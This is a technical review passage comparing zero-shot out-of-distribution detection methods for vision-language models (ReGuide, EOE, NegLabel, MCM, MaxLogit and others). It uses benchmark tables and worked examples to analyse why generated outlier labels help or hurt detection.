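Reflexive Guidance (ReGuide) uses a multimodal model instead of CLIP. The model first generates 20 similar and 20 dissimilar class names from the test image, and a program removes exact copies of ID names. The model then receives the image again with the ID names, the remaining suggestions and the option "none of these classes", and writes a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. The score is the highest value for an ID name after a softmax over all the confidences.

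CLIP computes each label's similarity to an image independently of the other labels, whereas the model in ReGuide receives all the names together and can compare them before answering. With suggestions such as "greyhound" on the list, GPT-4o corrected its answer for one ID image from a wrong breed to "whippet". Its overall accuracy on ID images rose slightly, from 90.64% to 91.59%, even though the suggestions included many close look-alikes.

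Kim and colleagues tested ReGuide on 4,170 images, with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID set and both near and far outliers. InternVL2 is an open multimodal model, tested here with 26 and 76 billion parameters. Each cell gives the results without and then with ReGuide, in percent. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 90% of ID images instead of 95%.

| Model | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
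| InternVL2-26B | 63.11 → 93.19 | 73.12 → 10.27 | 73.12 → 10.24 |
| InternVL2-76B | 75.30 → 90.60 | 44.46 → 64.36 | 44.46 → 8.92 |
| GPT-4o | 89.85 → 94.61 | 19.34 → 25.66 | 15.62 → 4.02 |

AUROC improves for all three models, but FPR95 gets worse for the two larger ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a few ID images with doubtful labels, for example because the picture contains several objects. For these images, the larger models suggest a name that fits better than the official label and choose it with high confidence. The subset has only 400 ID images, so 20 of them are enough to move the 95% threshold. Kim and colleagues argue that this isn't a negative effect of ReGuide. That is fair if the label is wrong, but if the picture contains an ID object next to something else, a user would still want the detector to accept it.

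ReGuide also tests fairly directly whether seeing the image helps. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write 40 names from the ID class names alone and gave this fixed list to InternVL2-26B. AUROC rose only from 63.11% to 65.88%, compared with 93.19% when InternVL2-26B suggested its own names for each image. A longer list might have done better, since 40 names for 200 classes is short by EOE's standards.

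Most of the benefit probably comes from the similar names. In three published examples (a dog, a bird and a texture), GPT-4o proposes nearly the same household and sports objects as dissimilar names each time, including an umbrella, a wristwatch and a bicycle.

ReGuide calls a large model twice for every image. Kim and colleagues exclude refusals and responses that break the required format. With ReGuide, the share of valid GPT-4o responses fell from 87.58% to 79.57%, so about one image in five had no score.

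## Measured gains on far, near and fine-grained outliers

Cao and colleagues tested EOE on far, near and fine-grained outliers. The table shows their results in percent, for CLIP ViT-B/16 with a penalty weight of 0.25. "True names" is the FPR95 of a detector given the outliers' real class names, where Cao and colleagues report it.

| Kind | ID set and outliers | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, EOE | FPR95, true names | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, EOE |
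|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | ImageNet-1K, iNaturalist | 30.92 | 12.29 | – | 94.61 | 97.52 |
| Far | ImageNet-1K, SUN | 37.59 | 20.40 | – | 92.57 | 95.73 |
| Far | ImageNet-1K, Places | 44.71 | 30.16 | 13.24 | 89.77 | 92.95 |
| Far | ImageNet-1K, Texture | 57.85 | 57.53 | 24.29 | 86.11 | 85.64 |
| Far | ImageNet-1K, average of the four | 42.77 | 30.09 | – | 90.77 | 92.96 |
| Far | Birds, cars, food and pets, average | 2.68 | 0.21 | – | 99.40 | 99.92 |
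| Near | ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 0.20 | 98.71 | 99.09 |
| Near | ImageNet-20, ImageNet-10 | 17.40 | 13.93 | 0.20 | 97.87 | 98.10 |
| Near | ImageNet-1K, SSB-hard | 88.71 | 85.99 | – | 64.69 | 66.36 |
| Near | ImageNet-1K, NINCO | 79.40 | 73.63 | – | 74.27 | 76.93 |
| Fine-grained | Birds | 83.58 | 74.74 | 61.23 | 67.51 | 73.41 |
| Fine-grained | Cars | 83.99 | 76.83 | 58.31 | 68.71 | 71.60 |
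| Fine-grained | Food | 43.38 | 37.95 | 11.34 | 91.75 | 91.96 |
| Fine-grained | Pets | 63.92 | 52.55 | 29.17 | 84.88 | 90.33 |
| Fine-grained | Average of the four | 68.72 | 60.52 | 40.01 | 78.21 | 81.82 |

### Far outliers

With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, EOE lowers average FPR95 by almost 13 points. It also beats four detectors that require training, whose averages range from 35.92% to 59.89%. CLIPN averages 30.39%, nearly the same as EOE, but needs a large extra dataset to train its second text encoder.

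Despite its average gain, EOE fails on Texture, where FPR95 hardly changes and AUROC gets half a point worse. CLIP can recognize many of these textures, since using their true names as outlier labels lowers FPR95 to 24.29%, but GPT-3.5's guesses didn't include surfaces or patterns. Its list of landscapes and skies suits Places much better, and there EOE achieves nearly half of the improvement that the true names bring.

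The tests with small ID lists are too easy to distinguish between good methods. Most of EOE's lead over MCM there comes from the bird list, where MCM accepts 7.10% of far outliers and EOE 0.12%. But MaxLogit, which uses only the highest similarity to an ID name, accepts 0.19%, just seven more images in 10,000 than EOE. With cars as the ID set and Places as the outliers, EOE does slightly better than using the true outlier names (0.06% against 0.07%), which can only be noise or a quirk of the label list.

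However, MaxLogit isn't a general substitute for EOE. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, it accepts 69.08% of the far outliers as ID, many more than MCM does.

### Near outliers

The gain on ImageNet-10 is tiny. If the test uses ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, ImageNet-20 supplies 1,000 outliers, so lowering the share missed from 5.00% to 4.20% catches eight more. The gain is larger, 3.5 points, when ImageNet-20 is the in-distribution set and ImageNet-10 supplies the outliers. Using the outlier classes' true names as labels would leave almost no errors in either case.

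SSB-hard and NINCO better reflect real use because the ID list has 1,000 classes. EOE still accepts 86% of the outliers in SSB-hard and 74% of those in NINCO. MCM accepts about 79% of the NINCO outliers, so EOE is an improvement, but neither detector reliably rejects lookalikes.

### Fine-grained outliers and a simpler score

EOE lowers FPR95 on all four fine-grained tests, by 8.2 points on average. Using the true outlier names lowers it by 28.7 points, so the generated labels provide a little under a third of that reduction.

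The main source of EOE's errors depends on the dataset. For food, using the true outlier names reduces FPR95 to 11.34%, so most of EOE's remaining errors come from poor guesses. For birds, the detector accepts 61% of the outliers even when it has the name of every species. Better guesses would help there too, but this version of CLIP can't tell many of the species apart.

MCM is also a weak baseline for this setting, because sibling names on the ID list pull down the scores of ID images. MaxLogit ignores the other names and avoids the problem:

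| Test | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, EOE | AUROC, MaxLogit | AUROC, EOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.89 | 74.74 | 73.00 | 73.41 |
| Cars | 72.18 | 76.83 | 74.80 | 71.60 |
| Food | 41.73 | 37.95 | 90.79 | 91.96 |
| Pets | 65.66 | 52.55 | 88.49 | 90.33 |
| Average | 64.11 | 60.52 | 81.77 | 81.82 |

EOE's average AUROC is only 0.05 points higher than MaxLogit's, which is no real difference, and EOE is clearly worse on cars. Its lead in FPR95 is 3.59 points, but this falls to 0.4 points without the pets test. (The paper's text gives 3.59 points as the gain over MCM, but its results show that this is the gain over MaxLogit.) Generated labels therefore clearly improve on MCM for sibling classes, but MaxLogit achieves much of that improvement without them.

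CLIPN does better than both on average, with an FPR95 of 56.05%, mainly because it reaches 53.33% on cars.

### Small images, sketches and other encoders

On CIFAR's small images, EOE usually helps, but it does worse than MCM when the outliers are house numbers from SVHN. The table gives FPR95 in percent. LSUN is another collection of scene photographs.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10, MCM | CIFAR-10, EOE | CIFAR-100, MCM | CIFAR-100, EOE |
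|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.98 | 5.78 | 64.45 | 68.47 |
| LSUN | 5.12 | 4.69 | 47.26 | 36.85 |
| Texture | 16.35 | 5.61 | 90.30 | 66.89 |
| Places | 36.55 | 11.94 | 98.42 | 77.60 |
| Average | 15.50 | 7.01 | 75.11 | 62.45 |

Fort and colleagues showed that the single label "number" is almost enough to detect the outliers in the SVHN test. A language model asked for things that look like animals and vehicles is unlikely to generate that label.

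Cao and colleagues also changed the style or quality of the ID images while keeping the class names, generated labels and far outliers the same. When the ID images are black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet-1K classes, from ImageNet-Sketch, MCM's average FPR95 rises to 70.13%, while EOE's is 42.94%. ImageNet-C contains versions of the photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. At the mildest of its five damage levels, EOE's average FPR95 is 15 to 28 points lower than MCM's for every kind of damage.

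EOE also gets worse under these changes, but by less. The tests use a separate threshold for each kind of image, chosen so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images. If the threshold were set on clean photographs and the detector then received sketches, it might reject many more than 5% of the ID sketches, and FPR95 wouldn't show that.

The improvement on far outliers doesn't depend on one version of CLIP. With six other CLIP encoders and three related models (GroupViT, AltCLIP and ALIGN), EOE lowers average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K by 10 to 23 points. On Texture, EOE's result stays within 2.4 points of MCM's with all of these models, because changing the encoder doesn't make up for labels missing from the generated list.

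### When other researchers run EOE

Later papers don't always reproduce EOE's advantage over MCM. Xu and colleagues, for example, found EOE slightly worse than MCM on ImageNet-10, where Cao and colleagues had found it slightly better.

One possible reason is that the language model writes a different list each time. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generate 30 lists for each of EOE's three prompts. They ran every list on eight image-text models, including two versions of CLIP, and averaged the results over the models. With the far prompt, EOE's FPR95 on NINCO averaged 55.2%, compared with 60.9% for MCM, but the standard deviation between lists was 11 points. A single list could therefore easily do worse than MCM, which uses no outlier labels.

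If GPT-3.5's lists varied as much, Cao and colleagues' average over three of them would have a standard error of about 6 points, as large as their gain on NINCO. Their lists probably vary less, because they set the sampling randomness to zero. The five language models they compared also gave nearly the same FPR95 on NINCO, which suggests the gain is real in their setup.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also use a softmax temperature of 0.01 for all their scores, whereas EOE's published formula implies 1. At 0.01, one label that fits an ID class too well can take almost all of the probability, so their version of EOE should be more sensitive to a bad label. They are therefore testing EOE's labels under a different score rather than repeating the original experiment.

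### Generated labels or dictionary words?

Taking outlier labels from a dictionary takes less compute than generating them with a language model. NegLabel, which selects its words from WordNet, has a lower published FPR95 than EOE on the usual far-outlier datasets, but the two figures come from different papers.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) ran both methods themselves in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. The table gives the AUROC they measured, in percent.

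| Test | MCM | EOE | NegLabel | CLIPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O | 90.52 | 93.11 | 94.83 | 93.76 |
| SSB-hard and NINCO | 63.72 | 67.85 | 70.44 | 82.51 |
| ImageNet-X | 74.32 | 77.07 | 72.15 | 77.08 |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 68.83 | 71.76 | 68.50 | 69.81 |
| Animals in camera traps | 76.42 | 62.71 | 78.74 | 61.60 |
| Satellite images | 52.80 | 55.45 | 53.73 | 55.89 |

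NegLabel beats EOE when the outliers come from other datasets, including the hard ones, but does worse than EOE on ImageNet-X. This test splits ImageNet-1K into 500 ID classes and 500 outlier classes, with closely related classes on opposite sides. For example, the dalmatian is an ID class and the Great Pyrenees is an outlier. NegLabel also does worse than MCM on this test, presumably because its selection rule favours words far from the ID names and so misses the most closely related ones. The methods rank in the same order on ImageNet-FS-X, which adds drawings, damaged photographs and other variants of the images.

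EOE may have an unfair advantage on both versions. Most language models have probably seen ImageNet's class list in training, so a model given half of that list and asked to suggest related classes could return part of the other half from memory.

Generated outlier labels can make detection worse on specialist data. In a camera-trap test, the ID set is 91 animal labels, and the outliers are pictures of 90 other animals and pictures with no animal. EOE's AUROC is almost 14 points lower than MCM's. Plain CLIP assigns the correct animal to only 8% to 15% of the ID pictures, so a guessed name could easily match a picture as well as the correct name does. NegLabel avoids this by using more distant words, and its AUROC is 2 points higher than MCM's. On satellite images, every method's AUROC is close to the 50% expected from random scoring.

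Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, warn that a large, unfiltered list of dictionary words can cause a detector to reject most ID images. Their method clusters the labels' text vectors, keeps only the cluster centres and removes those closest to an ID name. It then blends some of the remaining centres with ID names to cover the space between them.

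Ding and Pang report that their method improves CLIPN on large-scale and hard tests. Their score builds on CLIPN, so the improvement doesn't show whether their labels are better than EOE's. They made sure that their label list contained none of the test outliers' true names. EOE lacks this precaution, and its lists sometimes include a true name, such as "zebra" or "pizza".

### Outliers hidden in ImageNet

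Rozumnyi and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of label sources. Their new test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that carry an ID label but show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". Two annotators checked each candidate separately, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They kept an image only if they could name its true class and saw no ID object in it.

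These outliers are hard to detect because the people who built ImageNet mistook each one for an ID image. More than half are closely related to the class they were mistaken for. They also come from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style.

The study compares EOE's 500 labels with three larger lists:

- The dictionary list has 5,000 words from WordNet, which NegLabel's method selects.
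- The sibling list has about 19,600 names. GPT-5.4 wrote 20 close relatives for each ID class, and a program removed any that were ID names.
- The combined list has all of these, about 24,600 labels.

The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the eight models.

| Outliers | MCM | EOE, far prompt | EOE, fine-grained prompt | Dictionary | Siblings | Combined | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
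| iNaturalist plants | 41.8 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | – |
| Places | 58.7 | 54.7 | 66.9 | 47.7 | 73.4 | 63.1 | – |
| Texture | 55.3 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| SSB-hard | 78.2 | 74.7 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 22.9 |
| NINCO | 60.9 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7 | 78.4 | 70.2 | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

For plants and scenes, the dictionary is clearly the best source of outlier labels. The sibling labels work best on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but on Places they raise FPR95 to 73.4%, compared with 58.7% for MCM. EOE's fine-grained prompt also does worse than MCM on Places. A user who expects only lookalikes but receives scenes, such as kitchens, would therefore be better off with no outlier labels.

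Combining the dictionary with the siblings gives the lowest error on SSB-hard and NINCO. Across the thirteen older test sets in the study, the combined list averages 46.8% and the dictionary alone 47.2%, against about 54% for EOE's fine-grained prompt and 62% for MCM. Generated names therefore help somewhat with near outliers, but a free dictionary gives most of the benefit on these tests.

EOE's disadvantage may come mostly from the size of its label list. Its 500 labels can't include even one sibling for each of the 1,000 ID classes, whereas the sibling list has 20 per class. Asking for more siblings per class, up to 20, steadily lowered FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. EOE's results on this test also varied more between lists, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 for the siblings.

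For CLIP ViT-B/16 alone, FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 79.7% with EOE, 80.2% with the dictionary and 73.4% with the siblings. The test has 655 images, so each figure has a margin of error of three to four points, and EOE and the dictionary are tied. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, reaches 51.3% with the siblings, which beats the 64.4% of the best of eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned only on ImageNet images. On NINCO, by contrast, a trained classifier reaches 16.9%.

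GPT-5.4 may have had a small advantage on Fi-ImageNet-1k. It wrote the siblings, and the annotators saw its description of each image when deciding what the image showed. Images of things that GPT-5.4 can name could therefore have been more likely to be included in the test.

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the 13.8% for the true names that missing labels are what limits detection. That is probably mostly right, but the comparison favours the true names, because those 522 labels match the test's outlier classes exactly and include no extra names that might match an ID image. A list that covered the same classes without knowing the outliers would have to be much longer. When they merged ten sets of siblings, giving about 74 names per ID class, FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose to 60.9%, from about 59% with 20 to 40 names per class. The longer list must have contained more of the right names,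 but the extra wrong ones apparently cancelled out the benefit.

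## Why a label that misses the true class can still help

No language model can list in advance everything that a classifier might meet. Cao and colleagues accept this and argue that EOE can reject an outlier without having guessed its name. Their argument has three steps:

1. Real outliers are too varied to foresee, so the proposed labels will rarely include the right one.
2. CLIP gives a picture a fairly high similarity to the names of things that look like it, as well as to its own name.
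3. An outlier therefore needs only one proposed label that fits it better than every ID name does.

The main example in the EOE paper uses ImageNet-10 as the ID set and steam locomotives, a class in ImageNet-20, as outliers. GPT-3.5 had generated "submarine" as a look-alike for one of the ID classes, perhaps "container ship". Of all the ID and outlier labels, "submarine" matches the steam locomotive images best, so EOE treats them as outliers even though the label is wrong. With the two sets swapped, images of antelopes match "giraffe" best.

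These examples come from t-SNE plots, which place each image on a flat map so that images with similar softmax probabilities lie close together. With EOE's labels added, outliers of the same class form clusters, whereas under MCM the different outlier classes tend to overlap. The clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because every extra label adds a number that can separate images, so even poorly chosen labels might produce them. The plots also don't show what share of steam locomotives matched "submarine" best.

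### How close a near miss has to be

The third step describes the hard rule, which rejects an image whenever an outlier label wins. EOE's own score works differently. At temperature 1, the linear approximation from earlier implies that EOE rejects an image when

m − β × o − (1 − β) × a < t

Here m is the best ID similarity, o is the best outlier similarity, a is the average over all labels, and t is the threshold in the same units.

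Suppose a picture of a steam locomotive has a similarity of 0.25 to "garbage truck", its best ID match, and an average similarity of 0.18. With β = 0.25 and t = 0.055 (all invented numbers), the decision depends on the best outlier label:

| Best outlier label | Similarity | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| an unrelated name | 0.21 | 0.063 | accept |
| "submarine", a weak match | 0.245 | 0.054 | reject |
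| "submarine", a good match | 0.27 | 0.048 | reject |
| "steam locomotive" | 0.31 | 0.038 | reject |

Any outlier label with a similarity above 0.24 is enough, so "submarine" can help even when "garbage truck" fits better. But an outlier label that fits better than "garbage truck" isn't always enough. If "garbage truck" had a similarity of 0.28, the outlier label would need more than 0.36, and even the true class name would fall short.

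The threshold also moves, because it is set to accept 95% of ID images. Suppose "submarine" raises the best outlier similarity of the lowest-scoring ID images, such as unusual photos of container ships, by 0.03. Their scores fall by 0.0075, which lowers the threshold to 0.0475. The detector then once again accepts the locomotive that matches "submarine" only weakly. A near-miss label therefore helps only if it fits the outliers better than it fits the ID images close to the threshold.

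CLIP's tendency to match pictures with the names of look-alikes is well supported, since it also explains why CLIP mistakes a wolf for a dog. But the tendency affects ID images too, which is a real constraint, because more than 5% of the ID images in the NINCO and Food tests match some outlier label better than any ID name.

### Some guesses are exact hits

It's plausible that nobody can foresee the outliers in real use. Benchmark outliers are easier to predict because they often come from the same familiar categories as the ID classes.

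ImageNet-20 is the clearest case, because GPT-3.5's look-alikes for "horse" include one of its classes, "zebra". The test has 50 images per class, and EOE's net gain over MCM is only eight images. The zebra images could account for all of that gain, or none of it if MCM already rejected them. Cao and colleagues don't report errors by class.

Exact hits are probably even more common in the fine-grained tests. The bird dataset includes the mallard, the blue jay and the house sparrow. A language model asked for 500 birds beyond the ID list is likely to name any of these three that the list leaves out, and each would exactly match an outlier class. The pets test has only 19 outlier breeds, so 500 guesses could cover most of them.

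Yet EOE's FPR95 on pets is 52.55%, compared with 29.17% for the true names alone. If GPT-3.5 did find most of the breeds, the many wrong labels alongside them must have raised the FPR95 a lot. If it didn't, near misses may have contributed more to detection. The published results fit either explanation.

### Scenery labels and scene photographs

The labels EOE generates for ImageNet-1K mostly name scenes. They help a lot on SUN and Places, which contain scene photographs, but hardly at all on Texture. This suggests that labels help when they name roughly the same kind of thing as the outliers.

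On its own, the pattern could also mean that scenes are easy to reject with any extra labels. The random dictionary words that Jiang and colleagues tested make this unlikely. The table shows the change in FPR95 from each paper's own MCM result, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Outliers | EOE, 100 labels | 100 random words |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | −10.5 | −12.1 |
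| SUN | −14.9 | +4.0 |
| Places | −12.9 | +9.2 |
| Texture | +0.7 | +3.2 |

Random words make detection worse on both scene datasets, where the scenery labels help most. The two papers use different scores, which could explain part of the gap of 19 to 22 points, but probably not all of it.

The outliers in iNaturalist are plant species, and few of EOE's printed labels name a plant more specific than "sunflower" or "cherry blossom". The labels are therefore unlikely to match the true classes exactly, so the iNaturalist results are good evidence that labels can help without naming the true class. But random words do at least as well as EOE's labels on this dataset, so the results give little reason to think that labels have to resemble the true class.

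The results on SUN and Places can't show whether EOE's labels matched the true classes exactly or only came close. The list includes "Waterfall", "Iceberg", "Canyon" and "Rainforest", and scene datasets use names like these for their categories. Finding out would require counting how many labels match the 50 categories in each test set.

### Asking for look-alikes, opposites or anything else

Cao and colleagues also changed the request itself. One alternative prompt asks for classes that look unlike the ID classes, and another asks for unrelated classes without mentioning appearance. For "horse", GPT-3.5 answered the request for dissimilar classes with pineapple, laptop and mountain, and the request for unrelated ones with pineapple, laptop and sunglasses. The table gives FPR95 in percent:

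| Labels | Texture | NINCO | Food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 57.85 | 79.40 | 43.38 | 60.21 |
| Irrelevant | 60.69 | 79.36 | 41.89 | 60.64 |
| Dissimilar | 58.86 | 75.10 | 40.00 | 57.98 |
| Look-alike | 57.55 | 73.63 | 37.95 | 56.37 |

The clearest result is on NINCO. Adding irrelevant labels leaves FPR95 unchanged, so extra names alone aren't enough. Adding names of look-alikes lowers FPR95 by 5.8 points, whereas the five language models differ by less than one point on the same test.

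Irrelevant labels give worse results on Texture than no outlier labels, possibly because a name unrelated to one ID class can still belong to another. ImageNet-1K has classes for pineapples, laptops and sunglasses, so a list of everyday objects is likely to contain names that fit ImageNet-1K images.

The near-miss argument does not easily explain the results for dissimilar labels. NINCO's outliers resemble ImageNet classes, so names of things that look unlike those classes should rarely be close to the outliers. Yet these labels achieve about three quarters of the improvement that look-alike labels do. By this comparison, resemblance itself would add only 1.5 points.

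GPT-3.5 may not have followed the instruction, however. Cao and colleagues print versions of all three prompts for single ID classes, and each gives trumpets, helmets and rucksacks as the example answer for a water jug. GPT-3.5 therefore got the same example whether the task was to list similar, dissimilar or unrelated things. If the prompts for the larger lists had the same flaw, the measured difference between the three kinds of label would be smaller than in a test without it.

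The food results are weaker evidence about whether the labels' meaning matters. FPR95 varies by about 4 points across the three prompts, but requesting 300 labels instead of 500 with the usual prompt raises it by 4.7 points, to 42.63%, which is worse than with the irrelevant labels. The usual prompt for this test also asks for other dishes and doesn't mention visual similarity.

### When random words are almost as good

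Xu and colleagues compared MM-OOD's labels with random words from WordNet, using the 200 bird species as the ID set and the usual far outliers. Average FPR95 is 3.90% with MM-OOD's labels and 4.30% with random words. Nearly all of the difference comes from iNaturalist (15.23% against 16.72%). According to Xu and colleagues, random words do worse because they are too scattered, with some close to the ID classes and others far away.

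MCM has an FPR95 of 13.91% in the same setup, and random words achieve 96% of MM-OOD's improvement over it. MaxLogit, which uses no outlier labels, does slightly better than both random words and MM-OOD, with an FPR95 of 3.86%.

The likely reason is that MCM compares the best ID name with the average ID name, and every name on this list is a bird. Suppose a photo of a bird has a similarity of 0.32 to the right species and 0.26 to the average bird name, while a landscape has 0.19 and 0.16. The best name leads the average by 0.06 for the bird and 0.03 for the landscape, which is a small difference. If we add 2,400 random words with an average similarity of 0.16 to both pictures, they dominate the average, so the bird's lead grows to about 0.15 while the landscape's stays at 0.03. This works even if none of the random words resembles a landscape.

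Cao and colleagues' results with the same ID birds support this explanation. With 100 outlier labels and no penalty (β = 0), EOE lowers average FPR95 from 7.10% to 0.33%. Without the penalty, at temperature 1, outlier labels affect the score almost entirely through their average similarity to the image. Adding the penalty, which depends on the best-matching outlier label, lowers average FPR95 only a little further, to 0.12%.

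### What meaning adds to number

When the ID list is narrow and the outliers are far from it, how much the generated labels help depends mostly on their number and only slightly on their meaning. But ImageNet-1K's 1,000 class names already provide a broad average, so the generated labels have to match the outliers better than they match ID images, and whether they do depends on their meaning.

Many labels together can separate outliers from ID images even if each label does so only weakly. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of matching an ID image and a 15% chance of matching an outlier, independently of the others. With 100 labels, an ID image gets about 10 matches and an outlier about 15, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4, so the two groups overlap a lot. With 1,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 150, and the standard deviation is only 9 to 11. Almost no ID image would then have as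 many matches as a typical outlier.

This helps explain how NegLabel can do well with 10,000 dictionary words, most of which name nothing in the test images. Adding labels helps only if they tend to match outliers more than ID images. When Fort and colleagues doubled the number of labels by adding "the opposite of" each ID name, detection got worse. Real labels also aren't independent. Fifty descriptions of sunsets will tend to match the same pictures, so they add much less than fifty unrelated names would. The calculation also fits scores that add up many matches better than EOE's penalty, which uses only the best one.

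### Separating exact hits from near misses

The direct test would be to remove every proposed label that names a test outlier class and measure detection again. If F is FPR95, the share of the gain that survives is

(F for MCM − F after removal) / (F for MCM − F with all labels)

On NINCO, EOE lowers MCM's figure from 79.40% to 73.63%, a gain of 5.77 points. If removing the hits raised EOE's figure to 75.00%, 4.40 points of that gain would remain. Labels that missed the true class would then be enough for 76% of the gain.

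The hard part is deciding what counts as a hit. Deleting only identical names would leave "gray wolf" on the list when the outlier class is "timber wolf", although they are the same animal. A broader name such as "salamander" is also correct for three of the ImageNet-20 classes: the spotted salamander, the common newt and the eft, which is a young newt. It would make sense to have people who haven't seen the detection results decide which names to remove, starting with identical names and synonyms, then broader names in a second round.

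Removing labels also shortens the list, which changes the scores by itself. A fair comparison would remove the same number of randomly chosen labels that aren't hits, repeat this many times, and reset the threshold each time. Reporting errors separately for outlier classes with and without a hit would also show, for ImageNet-20, whether EOE's gain comes from the zebras or from classes such as steam locomotives.

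Cao and colleagues don't report such a test, and a published one is hard to find. *CLIPScope* (Fu, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses the WordNet nouns nearest to the ID names as well as the farthest, to cover as many outliers as possible. The nearest nouns could include both labels that name the true class and labels that are only close to it, so better detection alone wouldn't show which kind was responsible.

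Ding and Pang kept the true outlier names off their list and still improved on CLIPN, so exact hits can't explain the improvement, although synonyms might. However, their labels come from a dictionary, and they don't report how much adding the true names back would have helped. Comparing results with and without the true names should be easy for EOE, because its code is public and the test needs no new training, only the saved label lists and the names of the test classes.

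## Proposed labels that describe a known class

A near miss like "submarine" helps when it fits outliers better than ID images. Some proposed labels hurt detection because they also describe an ID class. For example, if "espresso" is on the ID list and a captioner proposes "coffee", both labels fit a photo of an espresso, so CLIP splits probability between them. The detector counts any probability on "coffee" as evidence of an outlier, so it can reject an image that CLIP recognized correctly.

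### Four kinds of overlap

The table shows one example of each kind. The last column gives the probability of the ID name at a temperature of 0.01 if the outlier label is the only other label.

| Kind of label | ID name | Outlier label | Similarities | Probability of the ID name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | sailboat | sailing boat | 0.300 and 0.300 | 50% |
| Broader term | espresso | coffee | 0.290 and 0.300 | 27% |
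| Narrower term | daisy | African daisy | 0.319 and 0.342 | 9% |
| Another object in the picture | bee | tickseed sunflower | 0.302 and 0.319 | 15% |

The first two pairs of similarities are invented. The other two are CLIP's values for real ImageNet photographs, which *NegRefine* gives as examples of ID images that CSP wrongly rejected. CSP is a successor to NegLabel that also joins WordNet adjectives to general nouns such as "creature" and "item". It accepts 95% of ID images when the threshold on its summed score is 0.91, so it would reject all four images in the table.

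Narrower terms may do the most harm, because CLIP tends to give specific labels a higher similarity than general ones. A broader term should therefore often score lower than the ID name, but it can still reduce the ID name's probability. If the ID name "espresso" has a similarity of 0.30, the broader term "coffee" 0.29 and "cup" 0.28, "espresso" gets a probability of only 0.67, still well below 0.91.

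In the bee example, by contrast, "tickseed sunflower" is a good outlier label because a photo of the flower alone should be rejected. It causes wrong rejections only when a bee is sitting on the flower.

Incorrect place names can have the same effect. One beach photo that wasn't taken in Costa Rica has a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" and 0.315 to "Costa Rica", probably because many beach photos in CLIP's training data have captions that mention Costa Rica.

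How much an overlap hurts detection depends heavily on the score. With EOE's temperature of 1 and β = 0.25, the approximate score from the previous section is m − 0.25 × o − 0.75 × a. Suppose the average similarity a is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.055. A clear photo of a coral reef, with similarities of 0.30 to "coral reef" and 0.33 to the outlier label "Vibrant coral reef", scores 0.083, so the detector accepts it. A murky photo with similarities of 0.26 and 0.29 scores 0.053, so the detector rejects it. If the murky photo's best outlier label had been an unrelated one at 0.21, it would have scored 0.073 and been accepted. Under EOE, an overlap therefore mostly causes the detector to reject images that match their class label weakly, at least until β is large enough to cause the collapse seen on ImageNet-10.

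### Espresso and coffee

The espresso example comes from ZOC, where Esmaeilpour and colleagues show three pictures from this ID class. ZOC classifies two correctly as ID, but flags the third as OOD because "coffee" and the other generated words together receive enough probability. They explain that the captioner writes "coffee" because a specific name like "espresso" may not occur in its training captions. A captioner with a limited vocabulary will therefore tend to produce broader terms for ID images.

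ZOC also makes the reverse error. It accepted a picture of guacamole, an outlier class, because the ID name "frying pan" matched the picture better than the generated words did. If the picture contained a pan or something similar, this is the bee problem with the roles reversed.

A better captioner doesn't seem to help ZOC. For its comparison on ImageNet-1K, *NegRefine* replaced ZOC's captioner with BLIP, a more advanced model, but ZOC still had an FPR95 of 90.98% on iNaturalist, compared with 32.20% for MCM. This would be expected if the main problem is that the captioner describes ID images accurately.

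### Coral reefs and volcanoes in EOE's list

A language model that sees the whole ID list should be able to avoid the names on it. But the labels that Cao and colleagues printed for ImageNet-1K include these:

| ImageNet-1K class | Generated outlier labels |
|---|---|
| coral reef | Underwater coral reef, Vibrant coral reef, Tropical coral reef, Vibrant underwater coral |
| volcano | Volcanic eruption, Majestic volcano eruption, Majestic volcanic eruption, Majestic volcanic crater |
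| balloon | Hot air balloon, Colorful hot air balloons |
| valley | Lush green valley |
| beach | Summer beach, Sandy beachscape, Golden sunset beach and at least five more |

The far prompt's grouping step may be to blame, since a summary of 1,000 classes could easily leave out the handful that are landscapes.

These five classes make up only 0.5% of the ID images. Other scenery labels could overlap with more classes, but the total is probably small. The hard rule's FPR95 on Texture was 60.58%, and it would have been 100% if more than 5% of the ID images had matched an outlier label best.

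This kind of overlap may even improve benchmark scores, because many of the benchmark's supposed outliers show ID classes. *NegRefine* cites a manual check in which 59.5% of a sample from Places showed an ImageNet-1K class, and its own check of SUN found 26.2%. If a Places photo shows a valley, the label "Lush green valley" helps the detector reject it. This improves FPR95, but the detector should accept the photo because valley is an ID class.

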